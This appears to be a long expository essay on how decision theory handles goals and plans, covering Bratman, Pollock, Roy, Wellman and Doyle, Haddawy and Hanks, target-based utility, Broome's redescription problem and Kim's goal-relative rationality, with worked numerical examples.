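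Under this rule, the agent improves its master plan for as long as it has time and, when it has to act, uses the best one it has found, which need not be the best possible. This differs from Simon's satisficing because Pollock sets no standard above which the agent stops looking for something better. Comparing entire master plans would still be a lot of work, so he assumes that most plans do not affect one another and that the agent can usually spot and repair the exceptions. How well the method works depends on how often that is true. The rule also does not specify how long to search. If a robot has found one improvement worth 1 and might soon find another worth 100, the rule permits it to adopt the first but gives no way to decide whether to wait.

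Pollock and Bratman also disagree about what it means to have adopted a plan. For Bratman, a settled plan gives the agent a reason not to reconsider. Pollock applies expected value to the agent's plans as a whole rather than to single acts, and under his rule any change that raises that value is rational, however firmly the agent had decided otherwise.

The philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Martha Pollack, who had worked with Bratman, studied how existing plans affect the value of new options. In *There's More to Life Than Making Plans*, Pollack and Horty (1999) include assessing alternatives among the tasks of an agent that has to manage its plans as well as make them. The cost of an option in context is the amount it adds to the cost of the agent's existing plans. Suppose someone plans to take a $6 bus ride into town and buy a $20 book. She then hears about a $9 exhibition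 next to the bookshop, and seeing it would be worth $12 to her. Going to town just for the exhibition would cost $15 with the bus fare, so she would not make the trip for that alone. But she already plans to spend $26, and adding the exhibition raises the total to $35. She should go, because the extra $9 is less than the exhibition is worth to her.

This example also shows an advantage of leaving plans incomplete. Suppose she has decided to buy the book but not where, and a shop within walking distance sells it for $26. Until she hears about the exhibition, buying from either shop would cost her the same. Afterwards, doing both in town is $6 cheaper than buying the book locally and making a separate trip for the exhibition. If she had already bought the book locally, the exhibition would cost the full $15 and she would stay at home. Existing plans can also make options less valuable, as when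 a plan to replace a robot's battery tomorrow reduces the value of recharging it today.

### Plans and strategies for ideal agents

The main reply to Bratman is that the standard theory already includes plans, which it calls strategies. Roy accepts this for ideal agents, which have complete and consistent preferences and can calculate anything instantly and without effort. They have no reason to leave details for later, so their plans can be complete. They do not need broad intentions to guide narrower ones, because their utilities already reflect all their priorities. A strategy assigns exactly one action to each point of choice, so it cannot contain conflicting instructions. An ideal agent also never needs to reconsider, because its strategy already covers any information it might receive.

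Roy's argument is convincing for such agents, but it depends on the decision tree containing everything that could happen, and many real surprises are things the agent had never thought of. Roy thinks plans matter to limited agents because they help create the decision problem. He describes a couple choosing between a concert and a football match. They could also stay at home, visit relatives or buy groceries, and they could go to the match by tram or bicycle and in different shirts. The choice has only two options because they already intend to go to one of these events and are ignoring differences that don't matter to that plan.

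Van Hees and Roy find that intentions help even ideal agents choose between equally good plans. In their model, the agent intends certain outcomes and has a plan that guarantees one of them, so it may intend to buy a lottery ticket but not to win the lottery. They show that these intentions can be compatible with maximising expected utility while singling out one of several plans tied for best. For example, if two routes to work are equally good, the agent can settle on the coast road without losing any expected utility.

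Plans are harder to equate with strategies when an intention has effects of its own. Terror Bomber might be prosecuted for war crimes when Strategic Bomber would not be, even if they dropped the same bombs with the same results. A tree whose only options are bombing and not bombing cannot represent this difference. Van Hees and Roy add a chance event that determines whether the school is occupied. Terror Bomber's plan is then to bomb only if the children are there, while Strategic Bomber's is to bomb either way. Van Hees and Roy let the payoff depend on both the plan and what actually happens.

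A harder case is the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka introduced in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would be paid before she was due to drink, and she could keep the money without drinking. She would therefore do best to form the intention and then not drink. But she cannot consistently plan to intend to drink while also planning not to drink. If she knows tonight that she will have no reason to drink tomorrow, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

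Van Hees and Roy prove that whenever an agent can choose to form an intention and could later act differently, some payoffs would create this conflict. The theorem does not show how often such payoffs occur in real life, but Van Hees and Roy point out that exchanges of favours can have a similar structure. Someone may benefit from sincerely intending to return a favour and later have nothing to gain by returning it. Plans to refuse threats raise a related problem.

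### Putting plans into the mathematics

In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy models two ways a plan could simplify a decision. "Cleaning" removes every option that gives the agent less than a chosen probability of achieving what it intends. Suppose a traveller intends to reach Paris tonight and requires at least a 90% chance of getting there. If the train has a 95% chance, the coach 92% and a standby flight 60%, she considers only the train and the coach. "Clustering" groups options that achieve the intention in the same general way, so she can choose between train and coach without comparing every seat.

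Her utilities stay the same and only the list of options changes, but she may now miss the option with the highest expected utility. If the standby flight is cheap enough, it could be the best choice despite the risk. A lower probability threshold would keep it on the list but leave her with more options to consider. Roy's model represents the benefits of filtering, but he does not say what the threshold should be.

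Roy also ranks options solely by their chance of achieving what the agent intends. He proves that, under certain conditions, this ranking amounts to maximising expected utility with a utility of 1 for any intended result and 0 for everything else. John chose this way in Las Vegas when only reaching $80 counted. Roy admits that one of the conditions is very demanding and that the 0-or-1 scale is only a cruder utility function. An agent with both utility functions still needs to know what to do when they rank the options differently. The mathematics can represent a commitment, but it does not determine how much that commitment should count against the agent's other preferences.

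### When to reconsider

Cariani separates reconsidering a plan from revising it. Suppose someone has tickets and a hotel room for a trip to see a musical in New York, and then learns that a favourite artist will be playing in Washington, DC. She has to decide whether to reconsider her plan before she can decide whether to change it. If deciding whether to reconsider takes as much work as reconsidering, the original plan has saved her no effort.

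Researchers have studied this problem in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent must decide whether to continue towards its current target. In a version by Pollack and Ringuette, the agent reconsiders only if a new hole is worth more than its target by a set margin. With a margin of 20, an agent heading for a 50-point hole would ignore a new hole worth 60 but reconsider if one worth 80 appeared. Cariani also describes simulations by Kinny and Georgeff, in which agents that finished what they had started did better when the world changed slowly. When it changed very fast, agents that reconsidered at every step did best. How stable a plan should be therefore depends on the agent's environment as well as its abilities.

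Points are easy to compare, but most decisions have no such score. Cariani argues that comparing the overall desirability of two options would take almost as much effort as deliberating. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in at least one respect that the agent can check with little or no effort. The traveller, for example, knows at once how much she likes the artist, before she works out what cancelling the hotel would cost. The rule is practical, but it could miss an option that is slightly better in many respects without being outstanding in any of them.

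### Is it irrational to stick to a plan?

The most serious objection to Bratman is that stability seems either unnecessary or irrational. If the plan is still the best option, the agent can choose it on its merits. If something else now has a higher expected utility, her earlier decision seems a poor reason to pass it up.

Bratman's original answer is to judge the agent's habits of reconsideration instead of each occasion. As Cariani explains, Bratman holds that keeping a plan without thinking about it is rational if it results from habits that are reasonable for that agent to have. Suppose rethinking the route to work takes a commuter 2 units of effort, and a different route would be better on only one of 20 mornings, by 15 units. If she reconsiders every morning, she gains 15 units but uses 40, so she is 25 worse off than if she never reconsiders. If she reconsiders only when she hears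 a traffic warning, and there are three warnings, including one on the morning that matters, she is 9 better off than if she never reconsiders.

This is a good defence of not thinking, and a supporter of expected utility can accept it because the habit it defends has the best expected results. But it does not justify keeping the old route after the commuter has noticed that another is better. She has already done the thinking, so ignoring the result saves her no effort.

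Bratman later addressed cases in which the agent does reconsider a plan. In one example, a pianist plans to have only one glass of wine at dinner because a second would spoil his performance, but at dinner he briefly prefers to have the second. Bratman argues that the pianist can rationally keep to his plan because he can foresee that, once the evening was over, he would regret having abandoned it and would be glad to have kept it. Bratman need not conclude that drinking the toxin is rational, since someone who already had the million dollars would not regret declining to drink it. In more recent work, he connects stability to self-governance, the ability to direct one's own life over time. Someone who drops her plans whenever her preferences shift has less of this ability.

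Critics question why the pianist's view after the performance should outweigh his view at dinner. As with resolute choice, any regret he cares about at dinner already belongs in the outcomes, and if he doesn't care about it, he needs some other reason to give it weight. The appeal to self-governance faces a similar challenge, because a person can also direct her life by changing her mind. Someone who cares little about continuity may see no reason to keep a plan she no longer prefers.

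## The view that expected utility already covers goals and plans

Bratman's critics argued that any regret the pianist cares about belongs in the description of the outcomes. Defenders of expected utility treat goals the same way. They have to show that a single utility function can produce choices that seem to follow different goals in different settings, which is easy in John's case.

### Three ways to include a changing goal

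Suppose John values having a bed tonight at 1 and each dollar he has left at 1/400. If he needs a room, winning the gamble gets him a bed but leaves him no money. If he takes the sure $60 instead, he keeps it but has no bed. If he already has a bed, he keeps whatever money he gets. The numbers in brackets are utilities.

| | Gamble wins (0.5) | Gamble loses (0.5) | Sure $60 | Expected utility of the gamble |
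|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a room | Bed, $0 (1) | No bed, $0 (0) | No bed, $60 (0.15) | 0.5 |
| Has a bed | Bed, $80 (1.2) | Bed, $0 (1) | Bed, $60 (1.15) | 1.1 |

John should gamble when he needs a bed and take the $60 when he has one, although his utilities are the same on both evenings. Getting a bed is an active goal only when his options differ in whether he gets one. This is a good answer to the critic who said that finer descriptions only record a change of goal after the fact, because anyone who knew John's utilities and whether he had a bed could have predicted both choices.

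Another method is to let the utility of money depend on the state of the world, which helps when John does not yet know what situation he will be in. Suppose he has to choose before he finds out whether a friend can lend him a sofa, and he thinks the probability that the friend can is q. The sure $60 is worth 0.15 to him without the sofa and 1.15 with it, so its expected utility is 0.15(1 − q) + 1.15q. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5(1 − q) + 1.1q, so he should gamble if q is below 7/8.

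State-dependent utilities are hard to measure. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that the agent has to compare how much the same result is worth to him in different states. An observer cannot infer this from his choices alone, because expected utility multiplies each utility by a probability. Doubling every utility in John's sofa state and halving the odds of getting the sofa would leave all his choices unchanged, so an observer could not tell whether he doubts that he will get the sofa or cares less about money when he has one.

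Finally, a defender can assign utilities to whole histories instead of final results. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, give the example of keeping a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. until 5 p.m. Checking whether this goal was met requires a record of the whole day, not just the temperature at 5 p.m. A history can also include the agent's earlier decisions, so a defender can give some value to carrying out a plan. Such goals are harder to express in reinforcement learning, which usually attaches rewards to single moments.

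### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

If utilities already cover goals, it should be possible to define a goal in terms of preferences. The obvious definition is far too strong, because it requires the agent to prefer every outcome in which it achieves the goal to every outcome in which it does not. A hungry monkey may have the goal of getting bananas without preferring a few bad bananas and a nasty fall to an uneventful day with none.

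Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, therefore compare outcomes that are otherwise the same. Let r be a description of everything in an outcome apart from whether G is true. G is a goal if

(G, r) is at least as good as (not-G, r)

for every r that is possible both with G and without it. It is a strict goal if the agent also prefers having G in at least one of these comparisons.

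Wellman and Doyle's main example of a context-dependent goal is someone who likes to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal for her, because her preference changes with the weather. Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to handle this. She can have a conditional goal that applies only when she is out in the rain. She can build the condition into the goal, which becomes not being out in the rain without a raincoat. Or she can look for the more basic goal behind her preference, such as staying dry. John's goal of having a bed is basic in this sense, and it explains why $80 matters so much to him on one evening and not on another.

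The definition has a weakness, however, because what counts as a goal can depend on how the theorist describes the rest of the outcome. Suppose the description treats "wearing a raincoat when not out in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat when not out in the rain" as two separate facts to hold fixed. Then whether she is wearing the raincoat can change, with everything else kept the same, only when she is out in the rain. Those comparisons all favour the raincoat, so wearing it becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that in cases like this, some other description makes going without it a goal.

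They also test what planning programs do with goals, including combining them and splitting them into smaller ones. If G is a goal, then for any H, "G and H" and "G or H" are also goals, but only under a suitable description of everything else. For example, if having money is a goal, then having money and a broken leg is also a goal when the comparison holds the broken leg fixed.

A goal cannot always be split into separate goals. A baker may want the oven on and a cake inside it, but having the oven on is not itself a goal, because heating an empty oven is worse than leaving it off. Similarly, a traveller may want a train ticket or a hire car, but the ticket is a waste of money if she already has the car. A program that pursued each part separately could heat an empty oven or pay for both the ticket and the car.

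Even a full list of goals leaves many choices open. It ranks one outcome above another only if the first achieves every goal that the second does and the two are otherwise the same. If John wants both a bed and money, the list alone does not determine whether he should risk $60 for a chance of a bed. Wellman and Doyle also acknowledge that their definition covers only part of what people mean by a goal. It includes what the agent finds desirable but leaves out any commitment to pursuing it, which Bratman thought mattered most.

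### Deadlines and partial success

Haddawy and Hanks, two computer scientists, work out how much utility different degrees of success should have. They begin with a simple goal that a plan has either achieved or not achieved by the time it ends. Like Roy, they find that choosing the plan most likely to succeed maximises expected utility when all successes have the same utility and all failures have the same lower utility. They add that this is the only case in which that choice always maximises expected utility. Considering only the chance of achieving a goal is therefore a special case of maximising expected utility, in which lateness, expense and near misses make no difference.

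Most goals are less strict. Suppose a robot has to put a block on top of a red block. Haddawy and Hanks assign a utility of 1 to doing this, 0.7 to putting it on a block of another colour, and 0 to leaving it on nothing. A plan with a 90% chance of putting it on a block of the wrong colour, and otherwise leaving it on nothing, has an expected utility of 0.63. A plan with a 60% chance of putting it on a red block, and otherwise leaving it on nothing, has an expected utility of 0.6. The robot should choose the first plan, though it would choose the second if only a red block counted.

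They handle deadlines by giving each moment a weight. In one example, a warehouse wants up to four tons of tomatoes within a 40-minute period, preferably early. A ton that arrives in minute i has a utility of 10 × (41 − i)/820, which falls slightly with each minute of delay. One plan is equally likely to deliver two tons in the first minute or one ton in each of the first two minutes, for an expected utility of about 0.970. Another has a 40% chance of delivering two tons in the first minute and a 60% chance of delivering them in the second, for an expected utility of about 0.961. Both plans deliver two tons, but the first is slightly better because, on average, it delivers more in the first minute.

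Adding up the minutes like this works only if the value of each delivery does not depend on the others. If the warehouse has no use for more than 100 tons, a late delivery is valuable when nothing has arrived yet but worthless when 100 tons already have. Haddawy and Hanks solve this by counting only the delivered tons that do not take the total above 100.

Haddawy and Hanks similarly assume that the value of achieving one goal does not depend on how far the agent has achieved its other, separate goals. The goals may still be hard to achieve together. For example, if the only road is muddy, it may be impossible to get a truck to the depot by noon and have it clean, but each result can still be worth the same with or without the other. If one goal changes the value of another, as when a loaded truck is useless without fuel, they treat the two as parts of a single goal.

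They accept these restrictions because a completely general utility function is little help in making a plan. A planner that can only compare complete histories has to construct whole plans, work out everything that could happen under each, and compare the results. The comparison doesn't show how to improve any of the plans. With more structure, the planner can reject some plans before finishing them. In the block example, a plan with at least a 90% chance of getting the block onto another block has an expected utility of at least 0.63, however the planner fills in the details. A plan with at least a 50% chance of leaving the block on nothing cannot have more than 0.5, so the planner can stop working on it.

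### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, connected utilities and goals more closely by showing that any agent who maximises expected utility also chooses as if it were trying to meet a target it is unsure of. They proved this for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and Bordley and LiCalzi later proved it for Savage's.

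The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let the worst outcome have a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Utility then rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve. The probability that an outcome is good enough to meet an uncertain target rises in the same way. It is therefore always possible to define a target T so that the utility of each outcome x is the probability that x meets it:

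U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

Let X be the uncertain result of an act. If T is statistically independent of X, then

EU = Σ U(x) × P(X = x) = Σ P(T ≤ x) × P(X = x) = P(X ≥ T)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The act with the highest expected utility is therefore the one most likely to meet the target. Besides independence, the proof requires utility to be bounded and to rise as outcomes get better. If the outcomes form a continuous range, utility must also be at least continuous from above.

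When John needs a room, his utilities for $0, $60 and $80 are 0, 0.15 and 1, which already run from 0 to 1. When he has a bed, they are 1, 1.15 and 1.2, which become 0, 0.75 and 1 when rescaled to the same range.

| | Chance that $60 meets the target | Chance that the gamble meets the target | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a room | 0.15 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| Has a bed | 0.75 | 0.5 | Sure $60 |

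If John cares only about the room, the target is exactly $80. If he cares only about dollars, the target is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $80.

Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that nobody could tell from an agent's choices whether it was maximising expected utility or its chance of meeting a target, so theorists can use whichever description is more convenient. This is a strong reply to anyone who says that the mathematics can't represent goals. But it doesn't follow that John has an uncertain target in mind. He knows exactly what a room costs, and the 0.15 measures how much $60 is worth to him without a room. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could be what the agent would get by staying out of the decision, a minimum it is unsure of, or what someone in its position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them.

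Thinking about targets can still make decisions easier. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss an investor whose target depends on inflation. Suppose she needs a return of 8% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low. A fund that pays 5% in either case meets her target only if inflation is low, while one that pays 9% when inflation is high and 2% when it is low meets it only if inflation is high. She should choose the first fund if low inflation is more likely. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that comparing chances of success in this way may be easier than working out state-dependent utilities. But choosing the fund more likely to meet her target assumes that meeting it is worth the same to her whatever the inflation rate. Judging whether that is true requires one of the comparisons that made those utilities hard to measure.

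They also use targets to model goals that may change over time. If today's target has variance v and its average drifts at random with variance s² each year, the target t years from now has variance v + ts². An agent can allow for this uncertainty when it decides which options to keep open. But its estimate of its future target will change as it learns more, so it may later reject a plan that looks best today.

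The equivalence with expected utility can fail if the options affect the target. Bordley and LiCalzi show that some shifting targets preserve the equivalence. If the new target is a weighted average of the original target and the result, a result that meets one target always meets the other. But people often aim higher when they are offered something promising, and this can break the equivalence. For example, someone who aims for $2,400 when it is available for certain, and for $2,500 when every option is risky, would make both of the popular choices in Allais's problem. No fixed utilities for money can explain that pair of choices.

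### When redescription explains nothing

A defender could still reconcile the theory with Allais's problem by describing the outcomes more finely, but the same method works for any record of choices, however erratic. We can describe each option as "x, chosen from menu M", so that the same outcome never appears on two menus, and then assign a utility of 1 to everything the agent chose and 0 to everything it rejected. Every choice then maximises expected utility, so no possible choice could count against the theory.

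Banning all such descriptions would be a mistake, because sensible choices often depend on the menu. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who likes apples but does not want to take the last one. She takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes that same apple when there is a second one beside it. Adding an apple seems to reverse her preference between an apple and nothing. A defender can reasonably treat taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different outcomes, because they are different to her.

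In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He takes the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen is good. Expected utility can explain his switch as a change in his beliefs, without adding new outcomes or changing his utilities. Suppose a well-cooked steak is worth 1 to him, a badly cooked one 0, and chicken 0.6 in any restaurant. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that the kitchen can cook steak, he should order chicken. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises his estimate to 80%, he should order steak.

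Krantz and Kunreuther's diner is much harder to explain in this way. She becomes less interested in her diet when she sees ostrich liver on the menu, but she may learn nothing about the kitchen from seeing it, and she may not care whether the menu she orders her salad from includes it. A defender can count the salad as a different outcome on each menu, but doing so would describe her change of mind without explaining it.

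### Which differences should count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to separate good redescriptions from bad ones in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. Splitting "home" into two outcomes removes the circle, as in Thoma's example:

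home after declining Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after declining mountaineering

To stop such splitting from making the ban on circular preferences meaningless, Broome proposes that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good reason for a preference, Maurice is consistent. If it isn't, "home" is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. Broome also considers a rule that lets Maurice distinguish the two outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them unless he has a good reason to prefer one.

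Either of Broome's rules would restore some content to the theory, but both require a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists follow the philosopher David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, only in combination with other preferences or with false beliefs. Broome argues that these Humeans cannot accept such a judgement. If he is right, they have to give up their view or allow any pattern of choices.

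James Dreier tried to rescue the Humean position by asking what Maurice himself cares about. His test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, having declined Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice in practice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean declining mountaineering. But he can say which he would prefer. If he had failed to notice that his preferences ran in a circle, he would have no such preference to support them.

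Mamou objects that this test splits the wrong outcome for some people. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would still rather go mountaineering than stay at home after declining Rome, so she fails Dreier's test even though her preferences make sense. In her case, the outcome to split is Rome. Testing every possible split would avoid this problem, but it would require people to consider a great many choices they could never face. Mamou concludes that expected-utility theory assumes that the description of a decision already captures what matters to the agent, and that a separate theory is needed to determine which descriptions do.

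A problem that Daniel Ellsberg made famous shows why a reason is needed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn with 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win £1,000 if a red ball comes up than if a green one does, but they would also rather win it on green or blue than on red or blue. The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than green, and the second implies the opposite. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that people may prefer gambles with known odds because they take less effort to evaluate. Since the two gambles in each pair offer roughly the same chance of winning, even a slight preference for known odds could explain both choices. Unlike a label invented to fit the choices, this explanation can be tested, for instance by offering slightly more money for the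 gamble with unknown odds.

### What the theory still forbids

Once the outcomes are fixed independently of the agent's choices, expected utility rules out a good deal. Suppose all that matters to John is whether he has a bed and how much money he has left. If the chance of a sofa is q, the gamble's advantage over the sure $60 is

(1 − q) × (its advantage without a sofa) + q × (its advantage with a sofa)

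The difference in expected utility between the gamble and the sure money follows a straight line as q rises from 0 to 1, so it can cross zero only once. Whatever John's utilities are, if he prefers the gamble when the chance of a sofa is 20% and the sure money when it is 50%, he cannot prefer the gamble again at 80%. He could defend switching back only by claiming that $60 and a sofa is a different outcome when the sofa had been more likely, and he would need some reason to care how likely it had been.

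The theory can also guide John if he can describe the outcomes before he chooses. A utility that a theorist assigns afterward to whatever John chose can't help him decide.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that if calculating takes effort, choosing the better option immediately has higher expected utility than calculating first and then choosing it. This is poor advice for someone who does not know which option is better. She needs a habit, a plan or a simpler rule, and someone has to think of it before anyone can use expected utility to judge it.

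If the traveller who buys flight insurance values an hour of relief from fear equally everywhere, she should buy the policy whenever the relief and the cover together are worth more to her than the premium. But if she values that relief far more at the airport than at home, she has a different utility function in each place, and expected utility doesn't help her choose between the two functions any more than Krantz and Kunreuther's model does.

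## The view that rationality is relative to the goal adopted

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Kim argues that a choice is rational or irrational relative to the goal a person has adopted for that decision. On his view, preferences still have to be coherent, but only within each decision. If he is right, the traveller does not need the same utility function at the airport and at home.

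### Choosing a job and matching it

Kim starts from experiments on preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on how the experimenter asks. In *Goal-based construction of preferences* (1999), Fischer, Carmon and colleagues had college students compare job offers that differed only in salary and vacation.

| | Salary | Vacation days |
|---|---|---|
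| Job A | $31,500 | 15 |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 |
| Job C | The student names a figure | 5 |

The students first chose between A and B. Later they saw A beside C and named the salary for C that would make the two jobs equally attractive. If a student says $40,000, she must prefer A to B, because B offers the same vacation as C for $3,500 less. Yet most students chose B and then named a figure above $36,500. A student who chooses B and later answers $40,000 accepts $500 for each of the ten vacation days she gives up, but her answer implies that she wants $850 a day.

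Experts show a similar pattern. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, asked Swedish adults and international specialists to compare medical treatments. In one scenario, a cancer treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients, while another killed nobody. Participants named the cost that would make the safer treatment as attractive as the riskier one, and later chose between the two at that cost. Across this scenario and a similar one about back surgery, the public took the safer treatment in 92% of choices and the specialists in 84%. Someone who is indifferent can take either, so no single choice was a mistake, but indifference can't explain why so many choices favoured the safer treatment. These figures exclude people who set the safer treatment's cost no higher than the riskier one's, including almost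 half of the public in the cancer scenario.

Fischer and colleagues explain such preference reversals by the purpose of the task. When people have to tell options apart, they give more weight to the most prominent attribute than when they have to make the options equal. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Slovic treats reversals as evidence that choices are constructed, an idea that Krantz and Kunreuther adopted.

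The experiments show that at least one way of asking fails to reveal a fixed preference, but the students may still have had one and simply been bad at naming salaries. Kim's case is stronger because reversals have appeared with many kinds of question, in real betting as well as in laboratories. If people do form preferences as they decide, rationality must require more than coherence. A student who has never weighed salary against vacation has no preference to make coherent and needs guidance on how to form one.

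### Why coherence across all decisions is too much to ask

One remedy for reversals would be to require all of a person's preferences to be consistent across decisions. Someone who prefers seafood to steak when planning a holiday would also have to prefer it at lunch, other things being equal.

Kim argues that nobody could meet this requirement. Any outcome might matter in some decision, even owning a donkey in a blue hat, which could be a lottery prize. To have preferences that covered every possible decision, a person would therefore have to compare complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle, and no human can hold such a description in mind. Kim compares this to asking people to rank alarms too high-pitched for humans to hear by how startling dogs would find them. It would be silly to insist that the ranking be transitive. A person also cannot build up her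 preferences one attribute at a time. A ranking of salaries and a ranking of cities do not give her a ranking of jobs, because she still has to consider salary and city together.

A more modest requirement is that she consider only what would affect her preferences if she thought about it. This is manageable when she is deciding which hand to open a door with, but her weekend plans might affect her family, her work, everyone she meets and everyone they meet. In *A Contextualist Decision Theory*, Afroogh (2021) suggests that the standard should rise with the stakes, so that choosing a surgeon for one's daughter requires more care than entering a small lottery. This helps her decide how carefully to think, but not which goals to think about.

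Kim's argument is convincing against a requirement to have preferences about everything, but less so against a requirement that the preferences a person has already formed should not conflict. The student has considered the same two jobs twice, and she can see that her answers disagree without thinking about donkeys. Kim objects that there seems to be no principled way to say which decisions have to agree with which under this weaker requirement. He returns to the problem only after working out what rationality requires within a single decision.

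### What a goal fixes

Within a decision, Kim requires coherence only among the outcomes the person treats as relevant, and the person's goal determines which those are. If Steve wants a cheap lunch, only the price matters, and if he wants a quick one, only the time matters.

Kim distinguishes goals from values, such as wealth, health and leisure, which stay fairly stable from one decision to the next. A value, like a goal as Wellman and Doyle define it, ranks two outcomes only when they are otherwise the same. A goal in Kim's sense selects some of a person's values and fixes how much of one she should give up for another. Mathematically, it is a function from those values to a ranking of outcomes. Two people who both value wealth and leisure might adopt different goals. Both want to get as rich as possible, but one while keeping her weekends free and the other while having one meal a week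 with her family.

Kim's main example is an undertrained runner who values both finishing a marathon and staying healthy. The runner's values alone do not determine whether finishing in pain is better than stopping in good health. The table ranks six outcomes, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), under two goals the runner might adopt.

| Outcome | Finish unless it causes permanent damage | Finish no matter what |
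|---|---|---|
| Finishes healthy | 1 | 1 |
| Finishes in temporary pain | 2 | 2 |
| Finishes with permanent damage | 5 | 3 |
| Stops healthy | 3 | 4 |
| Stops in temporary pain | 4 | 5 |
| Stops with permanent damage | 6 | 6 |

If the agent has adopted the second goal, it would be irrational for her to stop to avoid mild pain. Orthodox theory would allow her to prefer stopping, as long as that preference was consistent with her others. Kim's view is stricter in this respect, because it allows the agent only utilities that fit her goal.

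However, many different utilities can fit the same ranking. Suppose the runner has the first goal, and that finishing in temporary pain has a utility of 9 and stopping healthy a utility of 8. If she carries on, she has a 99% chance of finishing in temporary pain and a 1% chance of finishing with permanent damage. If permanent damage has a utility of 0, carrying on has an expected utility of 8.91, so she should carry on. If it has a utility of −200, carrying on has an expected utility of 6.91, so she should stop. Both utilities fit her ranking, so she needs a more precise goal that includes how much risk of permanent damage she will accept.

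### Judging the goal itself

If people could adopt any goal they liked, almost any choice would be rational. Kim imagines offering Steve two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a flogging. If Steve's only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them.

Kim accepts that Steve is rational in a minimal, first-order sense. But Steve can also ask which goal to adopt, which Kim treats as a second-order decision with its own standards. If Steve also aimed to avoid pain, he could not do worse by his own judgment, so it is irrational for him to consider only money. A third-order decision concerns how to choose goals across several decisions. A student might choose job B because she wants to save money, and then name a high salary for job C because she wants time to travel. Kim thinks the student could be rational at the first two levels but would have no coherent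 strategy for evaluating jobs.

He calls people who fail at the first level unintelligible, at the second myopic, and at the third flip-floppers. In his view, rationality, like competence, comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. The traveller who buys flight insurance to calm her nerves is intelligible. She is myopic if she would have adopted a broader goal after a moment's thought, and she may be a flip-flopper if she buys policies at airports and regrets them at home.

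This describes what might be wrong with her purchase better than simply calling it "irrational", but it does little to help her decide what to want. The flogging case is easy because Steve gives up nothing by adopting the broader goal. If one bet offered untold wealth and the other lasting euphoria, he would have to decide how much each was worth, and Kim leaves open which goal would be best.

Each higher-order decision also needs a goal. Kim suggests that the series can end with a goal that justifies its own adoption at every level, such as being a good son. But a man obsessed with money could likewise adopt the goal of making as much as possible at every level, and his indifference to the flogging would then count as rational at every level. To criticise him, Kim would have to appeal to the man's stable values and how much each one matters to him, which would bring back much of the overall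 utility function that Kim wanted to do without.

There is also a gap between Kim's theory and the experiments. He admits the two goals behind a reversal may be hard to identify. The goals that Fischer and colleagues tested, telling options apart and making them equal, come from the wording of the question and are not aims that anyone would adopt for a career.

### Goals as functions

Hedges and colleagues, whose voter wants only to back the winner, define goals more formally. Let X be the set of available actions and R the set of outcomes. A map p from X to R gives the outcome of each action. A goal is a function φ that takes this whole map and returns the set of outcomes that are good, given the map:

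φ: (X → R) → P(R)

P(R) is the collection of all sets of outcomes. The "context" here is the map p, which is narrower than context in the usual sense. It covers what the agent can do and what would result, but not whether she is in an airport or has just lived through a flood.

Let Im(p) be the set of outcomes that are available under p. A goal is context-independent if, for any two maps p and p′,

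Im(p) = Im(p′) implies φ(p) = φ(p′)

A goal is context-independent if only the available outcomes matter, regardless of which action leads to which, and context-dependent otherwise. Maximising is context-independent because the largest number in a set is the same whichever action produces it.

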